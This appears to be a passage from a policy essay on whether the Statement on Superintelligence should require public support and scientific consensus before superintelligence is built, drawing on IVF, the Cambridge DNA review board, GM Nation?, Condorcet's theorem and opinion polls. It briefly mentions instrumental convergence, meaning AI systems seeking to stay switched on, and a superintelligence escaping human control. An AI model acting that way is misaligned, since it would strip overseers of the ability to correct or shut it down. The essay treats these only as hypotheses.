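In his November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. If so, experts cannot give the public one probability to accept or refuse. They would have to estimate the risk after two years of safety work, or after ten, and how long people should wait for cures is a question of values. Somebody has to compare the options repeatedly and weigh their drawbacks, which a minister and her advisers can do more easily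 than millions of voters answering yes or no.

That is a good argument against a single vote, but if experts' estimates already contain judgments about what matters, outsiders have less reason to trust the experts without checking those estimates. Many of the people who know most about these systems work for companies that profit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that when Amodei published his plan, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

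### What this means for the Statement's first condition

The Statement already leaves the question of safety to a consensus of scientists. Defenders of elected government might welcome this as a kind of licensing, but it conflicts with their own argument about accountability, because voters can remove a minister but can neither elect nor remove the scientists.

Regulators do not always wait for expert agreement. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of the 11 outside advisers who voted had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that it worked. The decision may have been a bad one, but identifiable officials made it, and Congress investigated how they reached it.

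The first condition also requires scientists to judge how much risk is acceptable. If they all agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand, they would still have to decide whether that counts as "safely". Aviation regulators set this limit in advance. They require that a catastrophic failure be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers then show whether a design meets that standard. For superintelligence, a legislature could set the highest acceptable risk, scientists could judge whether a system fell below it, and a minister could be accountable for granting the licence.

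Under that arrangement, the legislature would represent the public's values, so supporters of this view would see no need for the second condition, public support. The Statement's signatories could reply that a safety limit would not cover lost jobs or concentrated power. A legislature could address those dangers too, but it would have to do so before a company built the system.

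## The case that a public-support condition is populist, obstructive or biased towards the present

Defenders of elected government consider a separate test of public support unnecessary. Other critics argue that it would do harm. They suspect it would let a frightened majority decide, make a temporary ban permanent, or protect the status quo simply because people are used to it.

The best-known opponents of a ban mostly object to things other than the public-support condition. Ball, for example, objects to global enforcement and to waiting for proof of safety. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. This puzzled Mowshowitz, because Krishnan had also said he didn't expect even AGI any time soon.

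In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, replied that a ban would be "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits to guard against largely speculative risks, and would help China.

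These objections apply equally to a ban that scientists alone could lift, so the case against requiring public support has to draw on political theory, psychology and the history of earlier technologies.

### Does "the public" have one will?

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller describes populists as politicians who claim that they alone represent the real people. An official who announced that "the public" had rejected superintelligence would also be claiming to speak for millions who wanted it, and might be tempted to treat them as if they didn't count.

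Americans disagree among themselves. According to Mowshowitz, the institute's polling found 64% support for its position and 5% for the status quo. But Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% think superhuman AI should never be developed. Someone who wants superintelligence banned forever and someone who wants it as soon as it is safe can both support a ban today, but they would disagree about lifting it.

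The political scientist William Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), arguing that votes often fail to reveal the will of the people because no such will exists. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three policies on superintelligence.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear the technology | Permanent ban | International project | Private companies |
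| Want the benefits | International project | Private companies | Permanent ban |
| Fear a world authority | Private companies | Permanent ban | International project |

Two thirds of voters could prefer a ban to an international project, two thirds an international project to private companies, and two thirds private companies to a ban. Every policy would then lose to another, so whoever chose which two to put to the vote could decide the result. Riker concluded that elections are good for removing bad rulers but cannot carry out a popular will.

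Critics who call the condition populist also argue that it rewards fear. People can picture a catastrophe more easily than a cure for a disease they don't yet have, so campaigners against superintelligence would have an easier job than its supporters.

Supporters of the condition can reply that a populist leader claims power in the people's name, whereas the condition withholds power from developers until people agree. The condition also doesn't require the public to have a will on every question. Voters would compare one proposal with the existing ban, and a vote between two options always produces a majority unless it is tied. This answers only part of Riker's objection, though. The voters in the table would lift the ban if the proposal were to let private companies build superintelligence, but keep it if the proposal were an international project, so whoever drafted the proposal would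 have great influence over the result.

Those who complain about fear assume that it would be exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. It is also unclear that fear would sway the public so easily. A reader of Mowshowitz's post thought people were so tired of hearing about one existential crisis after another that warnings about AI would "fall on deaf ears" until a real catastrophe happened.

### A ban that nobody can end

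The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls a political system a "vetocracy" when so many groups can block action that little gets done. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that the United States has become one. Its constitution divides power to prevent tyranny, and this worked tolerably well while the two main parties overlapped in their views. As the parties moved apart and interest groups multiplied, opponents of a decision could use each division of power to block it.

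One of his examples is the port of Oakland, which planned in the 1970s to deepen its harbour for larger container ships. Several federal and state agencies had to approve the plan, opponents challenged one version after another in court, and final approval came only in 1994. Vetoes that may each be reasonable can together stop a project. If a project needs ten independent approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each one, its chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

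Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, wants innovators to need fewer approvals. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He thinks anyone who wants to stop an invention should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The internet is his main example. The founders of the first search engines did not have to win public support, and would have struggled to explain to most people what they were asking for.

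The Statement puts the burden of proof on developers without setting a deadline or naming a judge. A developer that believes both conditions hold has no office to apply to. If it commissions a poll, opponents can object to the wording, and if it surveys scientists, they can say it chose the wrong ones. The ban continues during every such dispute, so its supporters win whenever nobody settles it. No official has a duty to settle it, so voters cannot punish anyone for the delay.

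Ball also objects to the safety condition. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If no one could, the ban would forbid the only work that could meet the safety condition for lifting it. A participant in the exchange that Mowshowitz collected replied that developers can prove safety beforehand.

A US rule on *in vitro* fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, shows how a condition can stay in force when nobody is left to judge whether it has been met. From 1975 the government refused to fund research on human IVF until an ethics board had reviewed the proposal. In 1979 the board found such research ethically acceptable within limits. The government did not act on this advice, and let the board lapse in 1980 without replacing it. The rule still required a review that nobody could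 carry out, so researchers got no federal money for IVF until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. Congress then barred funding for research that destroys embryos, and The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* noted decades later that federal money for such work was still unavailable.

IVF survived in America because private clinics could continue without federal funds. Superintelligence would have no such escape from a ban that worked.

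However, Fukuyama and Thierer do not give a complete argument against the condition. Fukuyama was mainly worried about governments that could not pass a budget or deepen a harbour. A society might reasonably make it much harder to do something that could kill everyone than to do either of these. Thierer makes an exception for inventions that threaten serious harm, so the disagreement is over whether the case for such harm is compelling. A 10% chance of extinction would surely qualify, if the estimate is sound.

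A better criticism is that the condition names nobody to judge whether the public supports building superintelligence, but legislators could correct this. They could name a body, tell it how to measure support, and require it to do so every five years. If the public refused each time, the ban would last because people wanted it to, rather than because nobody had the authority to end it.

Another solution is to delay superintelligence until a fixed date. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, force AI laboratories to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Its six authors, who include Kokotajlo, think people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it. A fixed date removes the danger of an accidental permanent ban, but the delay would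 end in 2040 even if the technology were still unsafe or the public had not accepted it.

### Would any earlier technology have passed?

The reader who asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's conditions thought every new technology, from the printing press to television, had caused a moral panic. So he expected a ban on superintelligence to last "more or less forever". IVF is a good test of his claim because it alarmed many people and pollsters measured public opinion immediately.

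The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on July 25, 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults, according to *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003). The interviewers explained that some people opposed the procedure as "not natural" and others favoured it because it let childless couples have children, then asked which view was closer to the respondent's own.

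The full results, in an appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), show that 60% favoured IVF and 27% opposed it. Among those who could explain how it worked, 75% were in favour. Even among Catholics, whose church had called it illicit, 56% approved. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* says people first reacted with wonder and hope, and criticises later attempts by some to rewrite this history. By 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

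So a moral panic in the newspapers does not prove that the public is hostile. But the same appendix contains a less encouraging poll. Louis Harris and Associates interviewed 1,501 American women that August. They approved of IVF by 52% to 24%, and 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. Yet 63% would have prohibited it until further testing had shown whether it caused birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately.

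Both polls also came after the birth of an apparently healthy baby. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the board that the researchers, Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, had begun their work about ten years earlier, and that only "small and knowledgeable elites" had been concerned about it until the coming birth was announced. For most of that decade there was hardly any public opinion to measure. A rule requiring strong public support in advance would probably have stopped Steptoe and Edwards because few people had heard of IVF, rather than because people feared it.

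The critics are partly right. People came to support IVF after seeing what it could do, and they saw this only because two researchers had gone ahead without asking them. Many other technologies probably won acceptance the same way.

But doctors could have stopped IVF after a bad start. If the first few babies had been born with severe defects, their families would have suffered terribly, but the harm would have gone no further. Other couples could have refused the treatment and governments could have banned it. Building first and persuading people later is reasonable when people can still say no after a failure, but they might not be able to if a superintelligence escaped human control.

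Weaker AI systems can give the public some evidence in advance. However, a well-behaved chatbot is not an example of superintelligence, whereas Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was an example of what people were being asked to accept.

### The reversal test

People might also refuse superintelligence because they prefer whatever they already have. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the one the other group was used to.

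The philosophers Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Suppose a critic thinks that a safe treatment to make people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to make people slightly *less* intelligent. Almost everybody says no. A critic who says no must explain why the present level of intelligence happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it. If she cannot, they suspect status quo bias.

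The reasoning is that when something can vary over a wide range, it is unlikely to be at its best level already. Someone who finds a shower running at a random temperature would be surprised if turning the tap either way made it worse. The critic can still pass the test by giving a good reason to keep the current level, such as the burden of switching or a risk of losses that outweighs the likely gains.

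The same test applies to how capable the best AI systems are. A signatory of the Statement thinks that raising this to superintelligence would be bad. If he also thinks it would be good to lower it by deleting the newest models, he is clearly not defending the present level. Otherwise, he has to explain why lowering it wouldn't be good.

Many signatories can answer the charge that they are biased towards the present. They don't think today's AI is the best possible and would welcome better tools for medicine or science, but they want to stop before people lose control. Similarly, a driver who refuses to go at 200 miles an hour but would happily go at 50 isn't biased towards her current speed of 30. Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose, and that they overlooked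 a way to answer it.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stronger version of their reversal test, the double reversal test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would put poison in the water to prevent this. If the extra intelligence is worth keeping, Bostrom and Ord argue, the therapy would have been worth taking without the accident.

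Now suppose people build a superintelligence to make up for the damage. It works, the chemical disappears, and nobody wants to switch the system off. This shows only that a safe superintelligence is worth having, which many signatories already believe. It cannot show that building one was worth the risk, because people are deciding after they have survived that risk. The gene therapy does not have this problem because Bostrom and Ord assume from the start that it is safe.

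Status quo bias could work for or against a public-support condition. Bostrom and Ord point out that the status quo can mean either the present state of affairs or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so a ban would change the status quo in the second sense. Some people might oppose the condition only because they are used to companies launching new technologies without permission.

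Finally, the test applies only to judgments about consequences, so it leaves the argument from consent untouched.

### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

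His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it increases the average person's life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

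Bostrom still thinks it is worth delaying superintelligence if researchers use the time to reduce the risk, and in most of his examples the best delay is between a few months and several years. He often favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system. A ban on development would rule out this approach. The best delay is generally shorter for people who are old, sick or poor than for people who are young and comfortable.

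About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay saves lives on net among people now alive only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.76 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by more than about 7.6 points, so a cut from 10% to 1% would be enough but a cut from 10% to 5% would not.

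This is a more serious problem for the public-support condition than for the safety condition. Time spent on safety research can reduce the risk. But suppose scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public takes another five years to support building it. About 310 million people would die in the meantime, and the delay might make nobody safer.

The result depends heavily on the promised benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's limit would fall from 97% to 33%, even if everyone shared in the gain, which might not happen. A signatory of the Statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

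Averages also leave out who bears the losses. One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since that averages 42 years per person. Few people would accept that bargain. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has less time to wait than a younger person would.

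Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and gives no weight to the generations who would never live if humanity died out. When he posted the paper online as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that other important factors had to be weighed before judging which timing was best overall. A commenter on LessWrong added that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of their own years of life leaves out.

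Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the question of consent again, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. But a patient who refuses heart surgery does not stop other patients from having it, whereas people who refuse superintelligence would refuse it for everybody. A dying woman could fairly complain if healthy strangers voted away her only chance of a cure, just as they could if she voted to risk their lives.

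## Whether the public can judge a risk that experts dispute

Brennan's competence principle would rule out a vote on superintelligence by people who ignored the evidence. Past disputes give some idea of whether the public would ignore it. The most useful are disputes in which scientists disagreed about the danger, so nobody could simply tell the public to trust the experts. In 1976 a city in Massachusetts asked a group of residents to judge the safety of genetic engineering, and this went much better than the British government's attempt in 2003 to consult the whole country about genetically modified (GM) crops.

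### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms. In 1971 one scientist objected to a colleague's plan to put a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, because the hybrid might escape and cause a new disease. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and discussed precautions in 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4.

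Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge. There were Nobel laureates on both sides, according to Cambridge Day (2026), and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. The city council suspended the disputed research and asked for a review board.

The city manager told the council that he had decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens on the panel, because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members (Sullivan, 1976). He also decided against a panel of scientists, because he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds.

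He appointed nine residents. The city's health commissioner chaired the group. The others were an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, an environmental policy academic at Tufts University. The commissioner later gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women to decide.

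The board's members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. A voter who gave the subject an hour a week would need almost two years to match that. The historian Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes the board as a "citizens' court" that wanted proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt. In comments printed with Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), Krimsky recalled the board noticing that scientists who called the research free of risk often argued by analogy or extrapolated from very little data.

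In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories. It had found that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages, according to *One city's concern*, a newspaper report of the time, so it added its own precautions to those of the NIH. Researchers in P3 laboratories would have to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside the laboratory. Institutions would have to train their staff, test modified organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and check whether bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines.

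The council adopted these conditions by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci in favor. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also set up a committee to oversee the work, banned experiments that needed stricter containment, and allowed fines of $200 a day.

### How scientists rated the board

Scientists on both sides praised the board on the night it reported. The biologist George Wald, who still opposed the research, said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and shown sober judgment, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than P3 work required. Both men were speaking informally to a student newspaper, but it is unusual for the losing side to praise the board that ruled against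 it. TIME's *Doomsday* reported that most scientists were relieved, largely because they had feared that local governments would impose crippling restrictions.

Others were less happy once the rules took effect. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote in a letter that Scheffler quotes. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delay and took some of his experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

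The board's decision has turned out well. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to the technique anywhere in the 50 years since, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. But a good outcome doesn't prove good judgment, and the board predicted this one no better than the scientists who had said all along that the work could be done safely. The board did show that people with no experience of the research could question specialists for months, notice where the evidence was weak, and reach a decision that informed people on both sides thought reasonable.

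The case is harder to generalise from because Sullivan picked the board's members himself, and they were not a cross-section of Cambridge. They included two doctors, an engineer and an academic. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, admitted that officials in another city might have chosen a more compliant one.

The board also answered a narrow question, whether P3 research in Cambridge would endanger public health. Park and Thacher wanted to know who would profit from genetic engineering and what people would use it for. The geneticist George Church later complained that the debate had dealt almost entirely with accidents and ignored bioterrorism. The board wrote that the wider ethical issues lay outside its task. But it added that the pursuit of knowledge cannot justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks", which is close to the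 Statement's second condition.

### GM Nation? and the people who turned up

The British government sponsored a public debate called GM Nation? in the summer of 2003 to help it decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. The debate's official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), write in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the government had promised to take lay views into account alongside expert advice.

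Anyone could attend the six main meetings, and about 1,000 people did. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008), a later paper by the evaluators, describes what happened there. Participants found booklets of arguments for and against GM on their tables but got no time to read them. They talked in small groups, each led by a moderator elected from its members. There were no experts to question, and participants often asked things that the booklets would have answered. Some groups had no supporter of GM to argue with.

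About two thirds of the 620 people who filled in the evaluators' first questionnaire had a degree, compared with a fifth of British adults under 75. More than half thought those present were not a fair cross-section of the public. Nearly 80% thought the event came too late to influence the government. Some said they were glad to meet people who agreed with them.

The organisers also invited written responses and received 36,557 forms. Of these, 54% said that GM crops should never be grown in Britain, and only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. The evaluators then had the polling company MORI survey the general public. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), 36% were against GM food, 13% were in favour and about two in five were neither for nor against.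 The questions differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the people who sent in forms clearly held stronger views than the public. Still, opponents outnumbered supporters in the survey too.

The organisers had anticipated this problem and recruited ten discussion groups of people with little knowledge of GM and no involvement in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. According to the Open University's free course *Achieving public dialogue*, most members had no fixed position and were less sure of their views than people at the open meetings. They didn't want GM crops grown soon either, but they preferred delay to a permanent ban.

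After two weeks of learning about GM, participants in the ten groups were more convinced that it could bring medical benefits, but also more concerned about its risks, especially its long-term effects on health. Learning more did not reassure them, although scientists and companies sometimes assume that people fear a technology because they don't understand it. However, ten groups are a small sample, and critics in *Nature* disputed the organisers' claim that the groups confirmed the result of the open meetings.

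The British public was probably as capable as the residents of Cambridge, but the people at the open meetings had only an afternoon to discuss a broad topic among themselves. The Cambridge board had months to examine a specific proposal, could question opposing experts, and had good reason to think the council would listen.

### When a majority knows more than its members

Nobody could give every voter 100 hours of testimony. Supporters of a popular vote might hope that large numbers make up for what each voter lacks, and the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that gives some support to this hope. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* voters, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and their mistakes are independent, so that one voter's error makes no other voter's error more likely. The probability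 that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
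| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large electorate is almost always right if each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right, and almost always wrong if each is slightly less likely. The theorem can't be used to determine which kind of electorate a country has, and there is no record of past answers about superintelligence from which to find out.

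Independence is just as important, and voters who follow the same media lose it. Suppose that 10 of the 101 voters copy a newspaper that is also right 55% of the time. Each voter is still as reliable as before, but the majority is now right only about 75% of the time, because the ten copied votes are all wrong whenever the newspaper is. With 20 copiers the figure drops to 59%. With 40 it is 55%, the same as the newspaper's own accuracy, because the copied votes almost always decide the result.

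Relying on the same incomplete evidence similarly limits an electorate's accuracy, even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose the published evidence about a technology supports the right conclusion in 70% of cases and the wrong one in the other 30%. Voters study it separately, and each follows it 60% of the time. A very large electorate will almost always vote the way the evidence points, so it will be right in 70% of cases, however many more people vote. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a general version of this result in 2004. If the companies building AI withhold their most worrying test results, the whole electorate could be wrong for the same reason.

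AI researchers' opinions are not fully independent either, because they read the same papers, train in the same laboratories and often work for the same few companies. Agreement among a thousand of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who reached their views independently. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it can't help decide how much risk is worth taking.

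### What people know and believe about AI

Most people have heard of AI, but many have not heard much. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. These figures measure what people say they have heard, not what they know. They also concern AI in general, and someone who has heard a lot about chatbots may never have thought about a system that outperforms all humans.

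The idea that AI could be catastrophic has spread well beyond specialists. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. They may not have thought this likely. Some may have been concerned about a 1% chance, and others may have said they were concerned because the pollster had just mentioned the risk.

Pew compared experts with the public in another 2025 report. In 2024, it surveyed 5,410 American adults and, separately, 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at AI conferences.

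| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Worried that government will regulate AI too little | 56% | 58% |

The first three rows do not necessarily show that the public is badly informed, because people who build AI for a living have reasons other than knowledge to be optimistic, and an AI researcher is not necessarily an expert on jobs. The last row is more surprising, because the two groups were about equally worried that government would do too little about AI, even though they expected very different things from it.

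Experts in building AI are also not necessarily experts in its dangers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. This is a basic idea in the argument that superintelligence could be dangerous. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that the worried experts were right, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. But many experts had evidently dismissed an argument they didn't know, or at least had never studied it.

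### What happens when people discuss AI at length

In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI chatbots for Meta. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, talked in small online groups and asked experts questions. They answered the same survey before and after, so the researchers could see how their opinions changed.

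By the end of the forum, majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive effect. Majorities would also let chatbots behave like humans or remember past conversations if users knew about it. The condition is more interesting than the approval because it shows that people distinguished between doing these things openly and doing them without users' knowledge. However, Meta chose the subject, and the forum considered how chatbots should behave rather than whether anyone should build superintelligence.

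The best evidence from a before-and-after experiment on extinction risk comes from people who are not typical of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Participants estimated the chance of several catastrophes, exchanged arguments for months, and could revise their answers. The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

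The discussion hardly brought the groups closer. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a follow-up study, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks working through their disagreement. The worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other group with 0.12%.

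Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. The experts did better, but both groups were far too sceptical. Looking at the results more widely, the institute found that accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk people saw, so the scores are no guide to whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

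If experts who dispute a risk still disagree after months of argument, ordinary voters are unlikely to estimate its probability correctly after an afternoon's discussion. This is a serious objection to asking the public for an estimate, and nearly as serious an objection to asking anyone else.

### Questions that lay people have answered well

The Cambridge board had to decide whether a particular kind of laboratory, with particular precautions, was safe enough to open in its city. It could add precautions until its members were satisfied, and it did not have to estimate the probability of an epidemic. A similar panel could examine a developer's plan for testing a powerful AI system and hear from the plan's critics. It could reasonably conclude that the testers depend too much on the company, or that nobody has explained how to switch the system off.

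Lay people have also done well at choosing between competing goods. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met in England for five days to consider AI systems that are more accurate but cannot explain their decisions. No expert could have told them the correct trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and they judged it case by case. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring and criminal justice.

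People can also sometimes judge that not enough is known. In MORI's survey, 85% of Britons thought that scientists did not yet know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food, and the recruited groups preferred to wait. They could reach that view without deciding which scientists were right. Similarly, a juror can acquit because the prosecution has not proved its case, without knowing who committed the crime.

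The Statement's second condition requires something similar, because the ban stays unless developers persuade the public. Voters would have to judge whether anyone had shown the risk of extinction to be low enough, not whether it is 20% or 0.12%. The Cambridge board's example suggests that they could do this if they had time and could question experts who disagreed. But the board let research proceed while the risks were still uncertain. It could do so partly because the city would be watching the laboratories and could close them. A panel on superintelligence would need much stronger evidence before approving development, and it would have to rely on the experts who disagree to produce that evidence.

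## How much support, lasting how long, would count as strong

A country of millions will never agree unanimously the way the Cambridge board's eight voting members could. So someone has to decide how many people must say yes to superintelligence before public support counts as strong, and how long that support must last. The Statement gives no figure for either. The question is not urgent yet, because polls suggest that most people in the United States and Britain would say no.

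### What the polls measure

Three polls asked about superintelligence or something very close to it. The Future of Life Institute published the first alongside the Statement. Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, ran the second shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The polling company YouGov ran the third for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

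| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% would wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, or never develop it; 5% favour the status quo |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
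| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A ban on developing smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |

The polls got similar results by asking different questions. Someone who opposes *companies* building superintelligence might accept an international project. In the British poll, 87% also wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, so at least 27% of the sample wanted such a law without supporting a ban. In October 2026 AP-NORC, which conducts polls for the Associated Press, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A person can believe that and still want superintelligence eventually.

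Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change how people answer. In 1940 the American pollster Elmo Roper asked one sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them, although the two answers have the same practical effect. If opinion on superintelligence behaved similarly, "Should the government allow companies to build it?" would get far less support than "Should the government stop forbidding it?", and an official could often determine the result by choosing the wording.

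None of these polls shows what would change people's minds. A scientific consensus on safety might satisfy a person who wants to wait, or that person might also want a guaranteed income or a say in who controls the system. Pollsters could ask about each of these conditions, but people often predict their own reactions badly, especially to something they have never seen.

A high threshold might be hard to pass. According to the Future of Life Institute's figures, 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If they never change their minds, support can't exceed 70%. A simple majority would then require support from about 71% of everyone else, a two-thirds majority would require 95%, and a three-quarters majority would be impossible. But some of the 30% might change their minds, as many opponents of IVF evidently did.

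### Britain's test for nuclear waste

The British government has had to define public support for a hazardous project. Under a 2018 policy, nobody may build an underground store for the most radioactive waste in an English community until residents have backed it in a "test of public support". The test takes place after years of geological and safety studies, so residents judge a particular design at a particular site. It can be a referendum, a formal consultation or a representative poll. The local councils involved can withdraw at any time before the test.

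Two areas have already left. East Riding council in Yorkshire withdrew in February 2024, within weeks of the plan becoming public, and Lincolnshire County Council withdrew in June 2025, after nearly four years of discussion. No community has yet reached the test.

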